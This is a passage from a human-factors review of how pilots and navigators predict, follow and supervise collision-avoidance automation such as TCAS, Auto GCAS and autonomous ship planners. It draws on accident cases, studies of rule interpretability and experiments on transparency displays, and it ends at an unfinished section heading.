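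Startle only partly fits the data. A startled crew should respond late, but most crews who missed the first few seconds did not respond later either. Of the 41 crews who had not responded to a climb or descend instruction at eight seconds and whose advisory was still active at 12, 36 were still not responding. Most of them seem more likely to have decided against responding, or not to have registered the instruction, than to have needed a few more seconds. A preceding traffic advisory should also reduce surprise, yet pilots recalled one before 80% of the resolution advisories they followed and 76% of those they didn't. Startle could still account for some of the weak responses.

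Pilots now appear to misread the advisory's wording only rarely. Under Method B, one of the 759 crews that received a level-off advisory changed its vertical speed in the wrong direction, which is good evidence for the "Level off" wording of version 7.1.

A pilot who understands an instruction may still not see the reason for it. The EUROCONTROL study describes a Boeing 777 descending to 4,000 feet while a Cessna Citation climbed towards it from below. TCAS issued "Descend, crossing descend", which meant passing through the Citation's altitude. The captain saw on the display that the Citation was below and thought descending would bring the two aircraft closer. The crew levelled off at 4,000 feet, ignored a stronger instruction to descend, and had only begun to respond to a final "Climb, climb NOW" when the Citation passed half a mile away, with 100 to 200 feet of vertical separation. The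 captain was applying a sensible rule, "move away from the other aircraft", but it did not predict what TCAS would instruct because TCAS was using a different rule. EUROCONTROL attributed this failure to a lack of training.

According to the SKYbrary article, only about 30% of training covers crossing instructions. Blajev and Drozdowski also report that 58% of pilots who hadn't followed an advisory had been warned in training that one was coming, compared with 46% of those who had followed theirs. Perhaps an announced exercise teaches the manoeuvre without teaching pilots to recognise when they need it. But the survey compares groups of volunteers, and pilots with better training may differ in other ways. The radar data have the same limitation. Under Method B, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-aircraft crews 40%, but the two groups also fly different aircraft in different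 conditions.

### Two crews with different rules

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two workstations alone. The main telephone lines and a visual conflict warning were out of service for maintenance, and he noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

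Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to the Tupolev to climb and one to the 757 to descend. The 757's crew obeyed. The Tupolev had already begun to descend. Its copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about either advisory, repeated his instruction to descend. TCAS issued further advisories for the 757 to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

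Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, in its *Investigation Report* (2004), listed the Tupolev crew's decision to keep following the controller among the immediate causes. It also blamed international and national regulations and the manuals of the manufacturer and operators, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid, while the 757's crew gave TCAS priority. Each crew had a written reason for its actions, and neither knew that the other had different priorities.

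The TCAS logic was as open to inspection that night as it is now, but there was no agreed rule about which instruction took priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ruled that a crew must follow the resolution advisory even if the controller says otherwise. Under the present rules, as given in EUROCONTROL's study, warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over TCAS, and a crew may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft but must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

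A clear rule reduced the ambiguity but did not stop crews from following controllers instead of advisories. In June 2011, over Switzerland, the crew of a Raytheon 390 business jet received a "Climb" advisory and then followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed within 0.6 nautical miles of an Airbus, with 50 feet of vertical separation. According to the SKYbrary article, the crew broke its company's procedures, both pilots were managers at the company, and investigators found no explanation.

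The reversal logic added in version 7.1 also makes TCAS depend less on both crews following their instructions. If one crew isn't responding correctly, TCAS can reverse the other crew's instruction and tell the non-complying crew to maintain its vertical speed. EUROCONTROL explains that this requires at least ten seconds since the first advisory, to give the crew time to comply, and at least four seconds before closest approach, to leave time for the reversal to work. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the first advisories and the collision, so the timing would have allowed a reversal. The change makes TCAS less predictable, because a crew that follows its instruction exactly can now have it reversed when the other crew doesn't comply.

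### When the machine flies the manoeuvre

Another way to get the standard pilot's response is to have the autopilot fly it. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to enter the required climb or descent without any action by the pilot, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Among the measures considered in EUROCONTROL's study, autopilot or flight-director guidance was the only one in the cockpit that could limit the harm once a crew was failing to follow an advisory. In its general guidance, however, IATA, the airlines' association, tells crews to disengage the autopilot and fly the advisory themselves, so a pilot who changes aircraft type may have to learn the opposite habit.

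An autopilot should remove most weak and late responses, but it would also follow unnecessary advisories just as accurately. A second Airbus function, TCAS Alert Prevention, is meant to reduce those advisories. After a traffic advisory, the autopilot slows the climb or descent as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, so the aircraft's projected path no longer triggers a level-off instruction. This leaves the TCAS criteria unchanged and brings the aircraft's behavior closer to what they assume.

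The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, takes control from the pilot. It protects against hitting the ground, not other aircraft. The system continually predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to enter a safety margin, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

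The designers of the ground collision avoidance system for fighters required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent a collision. They ranked collision prevention last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. Pilots could not work out the exact moment in flight, since it depends on speed, dive angle and terrain, but they can easily learn that if the system acts, they have waited too long to pull up.

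TCAS can't use the same principle. It must leave time for a person to respond and for two aircraft to separate, so it acts while the crew may still have a good plan of its own.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on the near absence of nuisance activations, an escape manoeuvre like the one a pilot would choose (conformance), and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Their survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), found that trust was associated with characteristics of the pilot, the situation, and experience with the system.

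These studies measure pilots' attitudes, not their ability to predict the system. A third paper by the group, *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), gives a reason to distinguish the two. Novices trusted the system about as much as experienced pilots did, but scored higher on a measure of potential complacency. A pilot who relies on Auto GCAS as a general safeguard has misunderstood it, because preventing collisions is only its third priority and it will sometimes not intervene when it might have helped.

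## Can people work out a machine's behaviour from its written rules?

A pilot can predict what TCAS will do from a simplified version of its logic, provided that version gives the same answer as the real logic wherever the difference matters. Predictions can fail because the simplified version is itself wrong, or because people who studied a correct version misremember it.

### When is a simplified model good enough?

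In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method for comparing a machine's written rules with a user's idea of how it works. They describe the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and describe the user's idea in the same way. Then they feed both descriptions the same events and examine every pair of states that the two can reach together.

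They look for three defects. In an error state, the user's model predicts one outcome and the machine produces another. In a blocking state, the machine can do something the user's model leaves out. In an augmenting state, the user expects something the machine cannot do. If no reachable pair has these defects, the user's model is adequate, however much detail it omits.

A hypothetical unmanned aircraft warns its remote pilot when the closest point of approach is 20 seconds away and turns away by itself at 10 seconds. If the pilot cancels the warning, the aircraft does not turn until 5 seconds. The pilot has learned only the 20-second and 10-second rules, so does not know that cancelling the warning delays the turn.

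| Event | Machine | User's model | Same outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds left | Warns, flies straight | Warns, flies straight | Yes |
| Pilot cancels the warning | Flies straight, warning cancelled | Flies straight | Yes |
| 10 seconds left | Flies straight | Turns | No |
| 5 seconds left | Turns | Turns | Yes |

When the pilot cancels the warning, the system enters a state that is missing from the pilot's model of it. Nothing looks wrong until the 10-second mark. For the next five seconds, the pilot expects a turn that doesn't come, and may conclude that the system has failed and take over just as it is about to act. Once the system turns the aircraft, its behaviour matches the model again, so a pilot who remembers only the turn has no reason to correct the model.

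Other misunderstandings produce the other defects. A pilot who thinks cancelling the warning also cancels the turn has overlooked something the machine will do, while one who thinks they can still cancel after the turn begins expects something impossible.

Adding a "cancelled" state to the pilot's model fixes it only if some cue shows the pilot which state the aircraft is in. If a colleague cancelled the warning before handing over the controls and the screen doesn't show it, the new pilot can know both rules and still be unable to tell whether the aircraft will turn at 10 seconds or at 5.

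The same test shows what a user can safely ignore. If the aircraft used one sensor by day and another by night, but turned at the same moment with either, the pilot wouldn't need to know which it was using. A user can also make a model less likely to be wrong by making it vaguer. "It turns somewhere between 10 and 5 seconds" is never wrong, but if the aircraft hasn't turned at 8 seconds, that prediction doesn't help the pilot decide whether something has failed.

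The rule "it picks the direction that gives the larger gap" does not always predict what TCAS will do, because TCAS also has rules on crossing altitudes. Adding those rules to the model helps, but it would still lack the low-altitude limits and the coordination between two TCAS units. A model that predicted correctly in every encounter could be nearly as long as the logic itself.

### Which conditions people forget

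Degani and Heymann's test requires a written description of the user's model of the machine. Javaux (1998, *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*) studied the Boeing 737 autopilot, with help from instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena, to find out what models pilots actually have. Nadine Sarter and David Woods had found that skilled, experienced pilots had obvious gaps in their understanding of cockpit automation, and Javaux wanted to explain why the gaps appeared where they did.

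An autopilot has modes that each do one job, such as holding an altitude or climbing to a new one. Javaux analysed four modes and found 44 rules for when they become ready, switch on or switch off. He estimated that the whole autopilot had more than a hundred such rules, perhaps more than two hundred.

Just collecting the rules was difficult. The operations manual spread the conditions for a single mode across several sections and was sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong. Javaux had to fill the gaps from a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and simulator sessions. Although engineers had fixed all these rules in advance, pilots could not read them in one place.

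His main explanation for the gaps is that pilots stop remembering a condition if it is almost always true when they use the rule. For example, pilots press a switch to hold the present altitude, which works unless the autopilot is following the glide slope, the radio beam that leads an aircraft down to the runway. They press the switch several times in a normal flight but almost never on the glide slope, so they remember the rule as "press the switch and the aircraft levels off".

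When a controller asks for a level-off during the final approach, the pilot may press the switch repeatedly without result. The pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors (the displays that guide manual flying) and reconnect the autopilot before pressing the switch. In Degani and Heymann's terms, a simplified rule leads the pilot to expect something the machine can't do.

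Rejected take-offs can mislead pilots in a similar way. Above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the throttle is still working towards take-off thrust. Pulling the levers back doesn't disconnect it, and they move forward again if the pilot lets go. Pilots usually practise rejecting take-offs at high speed, because stopping before the end of the runway is hardest then, so they mostly rehearse the case in which pulling the levers back disconnects the throttle.

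When a pilot rarely uses a rule, the whole memory of it weakens, and the pilot infers what is missing from similar rules. Javaux's example is the go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. In several other climbing modes, the autopilot levels off at the altitude the crew has selected. After a go-around, it does this only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and if the trim of the tail surface suits a single autopilot. Both conditions nearly always hold, so some pilots assume that the aircraft will always level off. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

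Javaux also tried measuring the logical complexity of each rule, by counting how many conditions a person would have to check on average before knowing whether the rule applied. Take a rule with three conditions that must all be true, and suppose each is as likely to be true as false. Half the time the first condition is false and one check is enough. A quarter of the time the second is false, which takes two checks, and in the remaining quarter it takes three:

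½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75

This measure identified the rules for changing modes during an approach, which Sarter and Woods had found troublesome. But it couldn't predict which conditions pilots would forget or what errors they would then make. The rule for holding altitude has only two conditions, and pilots still forget one of them. Keeping a rule short is apparently not enough to make pilots remember all of it if one of its conditions rarely matters.

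The evidence is only suggestive, and Javaux calls his results preliminary. He got his frequencies by interviewing instructors, some of whom rarely flew in normal service, and he was mostly explaining errors that people had already noticed. In several cases he did predict a gap that nobody had reported and the instructors then confirmed it, although they might have been inclined to agree with a plausible suggestion. He later published a more general treatment, *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002).

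If he is right, pilots will find TCAS hard to predict, because resolution advisories are so rare that pilots have almost no experience of any of its rules, let alone the exceptions. They will rely on analogy, as the Boeing 777 captain did with the "crossing descend" instruction. Moving away from the other aircraft is right in most encounters, so pilots will naturally remember to do that. Practising mostly ordinary encounters would strengthen the habit. For pilots to remember the exceptions, instructors would have to rehearse them far more often than they occur in flight.

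### Can people read formal rules correctly?

Javaux's pilots had learned their rules largely by using them. People might do better with the complete rules in front of them and time to think. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (*STL*, 2023).

Signal temporal logic is a notation for stating requirements on how things change over time. Its main terms are "always" and "eventually", each with a time interval. An engineer could write that a vehicle must always stay more than 500 metres from another vehicle during the next 60 seconds, and must eventually reach its waypoint within 300 seconds. Every symbol has an exact meaning, and a computer can check any planned path against such a requirement. For that reason, researchers who build autonomous systems often describe the logic as interpretable by humans.

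Siu and colleagues first examined the basis for calling temporal logic interpretable. They searched for papers published between 2012 and 2022 that linked the two, and found 25 that made the claim. None of the 25 had tested it by asking people other than the authors to interpret the rules. Three cited social-science research in support, but none of the three used that research in its method.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that specialise in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. After an explanation of the notation and some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases. Each case paired a starting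 position with a specification, meaning a set of rules that blue's plan had to satisfy.

Participants had three possible answers. The specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win. It was invalid if no plan could satisfy it, or if some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Participants received a small payment for each correct answer, and the best scorer got a bonus.

A made-up case shows why this is difficult. Suppose the rules require blue to reach the flag within 20 moves and return home within another 20. A reader can easily imagine a winning plan that follows both rules. But if a red player stands near the route and no rule requires blue to keep clear, blue can also follow both rules and run straight into the red player. The correct answer is "invalid" because the rules allow this, and a reader will notice it only by continuing to look after finding the winning plan.

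On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but slightly worse than the 15 cases someone could expect to get right by answering "valid" every time, since half of all the specifications were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they find one winning plan. Someone who checked a collision-avoidance system this way would tend to confirm that it can avoid a collision and miss the case in which it doesn't.

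Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was little help in spotting errors. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28), and some who knew the field did badly.

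Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. Accuracy did not differ significantly among these formats, although participants preferred the text. Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not produce significantly more errors either, though the trend was slightly in that direction. All the specifications were fairly short, with between 17 and 49 symbols, and real rules for a robot would usually be longer. The hard part seems to be working out everything that a set of rules permits, even when the rules are in English.

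This matters most for people who have to approve a system before anyone uses it. A safety manager who reads the rules and asks whether they could ever allow a collision has much the same task as the participants. A pilot in an encounter has an easier task, because the situation is given and the rules of a deterministic system produce a single action, so the pilot doesn't have to imagine every possible plan.

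Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that comes closer to the pilot's task. In it, Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers trained in a related logic whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the grid game, though they too had more difficulty when the right answer was no. They also had more training and only two answers to choose from, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the easier question.

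Training does not seem to be a quick remedy. Vinter and colleagues, whose work Siu and colleagues review, studied computer scientists trained in a specification language called Z. Years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. When a specification referred to real things, even these experts tended to rely on what they knew about those things instead of following the logic. Operators reading rules about ships or aircraft also have a great deal of such knowledge. Bollin and a colleague found that a class of students learning specification correctly answered 89% of questions about what a symbol meant, 79% of those about logical implications, and 63% of those about operations that were only partly specified.

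In a 2024 follow-up to the grid-game experiment, Hurley and colleagues gave some participants active practice and others practice with feedback. Accuracy averaged about 65%, and neither kind of practice made a significant difference. Practice in looking for cases that break the rules might help more. Siu and colleagues point out that auditors and quality inspectors spend their time doing this, whereas experts in formal methods mostly write rules.

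### Predicting a simple formula and catching its mistakes

Unlike the grid game, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked people to forecast a specific output. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

The model multiplied each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area or number of bathrooms, by a fixed weight in dollars and added up the results. Some participants saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. Within each group, some saw the formula with all its weights, and the rest saw only the output. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed. After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the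 model would predict for each new apartment. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's output best, which is direct evidence that a short, visible rule improves prediction. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average. But people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind even those who saw no formula and had to learn from examples. The researchers hadn't planned the eight-feature comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. A formula with more terms than a person can comfortably add up may interfere with the rough impression people form by watching the model.

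The researchers also tested whether people could tell when the model was badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who had seen the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who hadn't, even though the formula showed them the bathroom weight that caused the error.

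For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how closely they followed the model, so the harm seems to depend on how strange the case is. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The harm apparently arose because people were busy with the numbers and overlooked the odd apartment, not because they understood the formula.

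An operator supervising a collision-avoidance system needs to predict what it will do and notice when its rules handle an encounter badly. A navigator comparing the passing distance with the published threshold could predict the manoeuvre correctly but overlook that the other ship is towing a barge. If the analogy holds, navigators should form their own view of the traffic before turning to the rule.

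The first experiment also supports the earlier warning about ratings. Participants who saw the two-feature formula said they were more confident in the model than those who had the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant in the second experiment.

Designers can have a system explain each decision as it makes it, instead of publishing the whole rule. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of explanation in a system that advises people with diabetes. A rule-based explanation gives the threshold that decided the advice, while an example-based one refers to past situations in which similar advice turned out to be right or wrong. The rule-based explanations helped participants identify the decisive factor, but the paper reports that neither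 kind enabled them to learn to predict the system's behaviour.

An explanation of one decision reveals one threshold, under the conditions that applied at the time. To predict the next decision, a person has to remember many such explanations and work out how they fit together, including which threshold takes priority. Someone with the full set of rules at least has all this information in one place.

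### How far do these results apply to trained operators?

The 45% from the grid game may not hold in a cockpit or on a ship's bridge, because the participants were new to the task, most had no training in the notation, and a mistake cost them 67 cents. Siu and colleagues make the same point and decline to draw conclusions about how well people would check real robots. The apartment-price task is even less like those settings. A professional who has spent years with one system also knows roughly how often and where it goes wrong, which the volunteers in these experiments did not.

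Real protocols can also be much shorter than the logic behind them. "Follow the resolution advisory, even if the controller says otherwise" takes no calculation, and crews can drill it until it is automatic. Crews now almost never move the wrong way when told to level off. But drilling their response to an advisory does not help them predict whether one will come or which direction it will give.

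Lack of training doesn't explain Javaux's results either, because his subjects flew the aircraft as airline pilots. They knew the ordinary cases well but forgot the rare conditions, and more ordinary flying would presumably widen that gap. The volunteers in the grid game had a different problem: they had the rules in front of them but failed to search for the bad case. A trained operator could easily have both problems.

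A more promising reply is that designers can choose behaviour that fits a short description. The ground-avoidance system on fighters can be described to pilots as "if it pulls up, you have left your own recovery too late". This omits the speed, the dive angle and the terrain map, but it is still close to adequate, in Degani and Heymann's sense, for the pilot's purpose, and publishing the formula would have added little.

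None of the experiments in this section compares explicit rules with an adaptive policy in automated collision avoidance. To make that comparison, researchers would ask pilots or navigators to predict a system's actions in a series of encounters. Half would get a system that follows written rules and half an optimised or learned one, and both groups would have equal time to study or practise.

The apartment experiments suggest how to keep such a comparison fair. The researchers could start with encounters in which both systems take the same action at the same moment, so that any difference in the forecasts comes from what the participants know about each system and not from one manoeuvre being more natural. They would then need encounters in which a rarely used condition changes the outcome. Participants who had studied the rules might foresee the change if they remembered the condition,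 but those who had learned only by watching would have little chance unless their practice had included a similar case.

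## Does showing the system's reasoning during an encounter help?

A pilot who knew every TCAS rule would still lack some of the numbers the rules use, such as TCAS's estimate of the other aircraft's vertical speed. If the display showed that estimate, the crew could spot when it was out of date and expect an unnecessary instruction.

### What a display adds to a written rule

A written rule has to cover every encounter, so it can't include the details of the current one. A display can show what the system has detected, how it has judged the risk, what it plans to do and why. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed such a display for a ship that avoids collisions by itself while a navigator supervises, possibly from shore. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory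 Control*, describes the groundwork, which included observing and interviewing 11 navigators to learn what a supervisor would need to know.

The designers sorted this information into three layers and illustrated them with a radar picture of two ships meeting head-on. The decision layer shows the ship's planned track in three six-minute steps and labels the ship "GW", for "give way". A panel lists the ship's current and next actions. The navigator can see from this that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

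The analysis layer adds the reasons. It colours the oncoming ship red because it would pass closer to the supervised ship than the permitted minimum, and another ship orange because it matters for the avoidance manoeuvre. The layer also marks where the supervised ship can manoeuvre over the next six minutes and lists the factors the system used to choose a safe speed. The input layer marks every object the system has detected and shows the state of its sensors.

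The navigator gets the decision first and can then work back through the reasons, the reverse of the computer's processing order. Van de Merwe and colleagues argue that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. They also expected that showing everything at once would overload people.

With the layers, a navigator can distinguish mistakes that look the same from outside. Suppose a fishing boat is ahead and the ship is holding its course. If the boat has no marker, the system hasn't detected it. If the marker has no colour, the system has detected the boat and classified it as harmless. If the marker is red and the planned track bends away from the boat in six minutes, the system plans to turn, but later than the navigator might like. Someone who knew only the written rules couldn't tell these cases apart, because the rules are the same in all three.

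The decision layer also changes what the navigator has to predict. The next turn is already on the screen, so the navigator mainly has to judge whether the system will keep to its plan if the other ship does something unexpected.

### What navigators gained from the layers

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on this kind of display, none of them at sea. About half were military, and most of those concerned drones or support for ground troops. People who saw more of a system's reasoning generally had better situation awareness and performed better, without extra mental workload when they were supervising the system or responding to its proposals. But the results varied, even between experiments based on the same theory.

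The group then ran an experiment with 34 navigators, published in 2024 as *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. The navigators had to interpret what an automated collision and grounding avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data. The situations had two levels of complexity, and in the more complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy or another vessel ruled out some of the possible manoeuvres.

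More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic made nearly every measure worse at every level of transparency. The exception was understanding, the second of the three levels of situation awareness, which comes after noticing and before projecting ahead. A more transparent display cancelled out the effect of complexity on understanding. This is useful to designers because supervisors are most likely to need help in complex traffic.

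The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. This doesn't contradict the finding on workload, because reading can take a while without being hard work. Navigators usually have time to read, unlike pilots waiting for a resolution advisory. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to take care with time-critical applications.

The prepared situations left out bad weather and technical failures, and never put the ship in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time. This made the experiment manageable, but without technical failures it probably can't show whether the input layer helps a navigator notice a failed sensor, which is one of the layer's most obvious uses.

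*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results. The researchers tested layers that used labels, diagrams and simulations with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers didn't improve situation awareness evenly across its three levels, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

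Showing a simulated future path may encourage passivity because navigators no longer have to project the path themselves. When the system is right, passive and attentive navigators both approve its proposals, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether a navigator was paying attention. It might help if navigators made their own judgement first, as in the apartment-price experiments. They could enter a plan before the ship's display shows the system's, although this would use some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

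These ship studies have overlapping authors. Van de Merwe co-wrote the paper by Madsen and colleagues, and Madsen and Brandsæter co-wrote the study by Jose and colleagues on explaining a ship planner's choices. Their broad agreement is therefore probably weaker support than the same agreement among unconnected groups.

### A confidence figure beside the advice

A system can show an estimate of how likely its advice is to be right, instead of the reasons for it. In *When Transparency Fails* (2022), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tried this with Caskade, a decision aid for ships. In an earlier experiment, people had followed Caskade's advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. The researchers hoped that a confidence figure would help people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. They reported further analyses in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025).

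Fifty-six psychology students played a simplified online game in which another ship approached. After 16 seconds, Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or not turning. The student then had eight seconds to pause the game and choose a manoeuvre.

Caskade gave each turn three penalties between 0 and 1: for a small passing distance, for departing from the original course, and for breaking the rule that favours turning right. It recommended the turn with the smaller total. In an invented example, a left turn scores 0.1 for distance, 0.2 for the detour and 1.0 for breaking the rule, a total of 1.3, while a right turn scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0, a total of 1.5. Caskade would recommend turning left, even though that breaks the rule.

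Half the students saw a confidence figure next to each recommendation. The researchers set this figure lower in encounters where left and right turns were nearly equally safe, and programmed Caskade to make more errors in those encounters.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Turn advice followed (both groups) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
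| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The figure made no significant difference to how often students followed the advice (75% with it and 72% without), how far they passed from the other ship, or how much they trusted Caskade. A Bayesian test of compliance gave moderate support for "no difference", favouring it by about three to one. When the advice was wrong, students who saw the figure followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who didn't. That difference wasn't significant either, but a cue meant to help people catch errors should have lowered the rate.

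The displayed confidence may itself be part of the reason. It ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the advice ranged from 59% to 100% correct, so it was too high for the worst advice and too low for the best. The students as a whole also followed the advice less as difficulty rose, perhaps because they could already tell from the picture, or from their scores after each trial, which encounters were hard. A confidence figure also doesn't show what to check, so a student who saw "67%" and doubted the advice still had to work out the geometry alone.

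The whole experiment is also harder to interpret because Caskade's supposedly wrong advice was safer to follow than to reject. On the trials with that advice, students who followed it passed an average of 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed only 21 pixels away. The experiment's definition of an error also took account of efficiency and the rules of the road, but it is hard to blame students for following advice that kept them further from a collision.

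Pharmer and colleagues also tested explaining the criteria in advance, which is closer to giving operators a written rule. They told 72 students that Caskade considered safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, but not how it combined them. The students followed its advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time. The researchers consider this an improvement on the earlier experiment, in which Caskade ignored the regulations. They argue that people accept a breach of a rule more readily if they know the system has taken the rule into account.

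It is plausible that showing the system's reasoning helps, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives the earlier experiment's figure for left turns as 48% in one place and 63% in another, perhaps because they cover different trials. The later experiment's 61% is an increase only over the lower figure. Caskade's algorithm also changed between the two experiments, so any difference may not be due to the explanation. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, reporting first that passing distances improved and later that they didn't.

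In this experiment, the students' trust ratings poorly predicted whether they followed the advice. The correlation was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the differences in compliance.

### Explaining a choice by comparison

When people ask why something happened, they often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose and colleagues designed their explanations for the ship planner around this observation. Their program produces contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative and show the navigator the main way in which the proposal is better.

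The earlier cost function example, where the ship slowed down because that option had the lowest total, can illustrate the method. The figures are invented, and the deviation costs are now split between speed and course.

| Cost | Slow down (proposed) | Hold course and speed | Turn to starboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision risk | 9 | 58 | 4 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Change of speed | 8 | 0 | 0 |
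| Change of course | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 17 | 60 | 18 |

The program always compares the proposed manoeuvre with holding the original course and speed. It also compares the proposal with one other manoeuvre of a kind a seafarer might ask about, such as a turn to starboard. In that case, it uses the starboard turn with the lowest total cost among those the planner considered.

Next, the program compares the costs term by term, keeps those on which the proposal does better, and picks the one with the largest difference. When the proposal is compared with holding course, that term is collision risk, which falls from 58 to 9. "49 points less risk" is of little use to a navigator, so the program replaces the score with a familiar measure. For collision risk, this is the distance at the closest point of approach, and for a breach of the COLREGs it would be the rule number. A template then turns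 the result into a sentence, such as "Slowing down passes the other vessel at 500 metres; holding course passes it at 60 metres."

The proposal to slow down does better than the starboard turn on only one term, the change of course. The method would therefore produce a sentence like "Slowing down keeps to the planned course; turning to starboard departs from it by 30 degrees." This is true, but it omits that the starboard turn has less than half the collision risk, because the method discards every term on which the alternative is better. The sentence also doesn't show that the decision was close, at 17 points to 18.

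The screen shows both paths, so an attentive navigator might notice that the turn leaves more room. But someone who relied on the sentence could approve the proposal without knowing about the option they would have preferred. Adding the alternative's main advantage to each explanation would fix this, but navigators would have more to read.

The four officers in the study by Jose and colleagues saw these explanations in videos of simulated encounters involving an eight-metre boat, and could pause and rewind before deciding. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning, and liked being able to compare the proposal with an alternative. One said the comparison had helped them decide to accept the proposal in the encounter with two oncoming ships. The officers were less sure that they had enough information to decide, possibly because the screen lacked the plotting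 tools and camera views that a navigator normally has.

The officers' answers also pointed to extra workload. One ignored the explanations in the simplest encounter because the path on the map was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Another comment was that comparing a proposal with slowing down was of little use, since ships rarely slow down to avoid one another. Three of the four officers would have preferred to choose the alternative used in the comparison themselves. A reasonable design would always show the planned path and give an explanation when the navigator asks for one, which Jose and colleagues suggest as a next step.

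The study had only four participants and every trial included explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved their decisions. The researchers add that the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty.

### Advice that matches the controller's own habits

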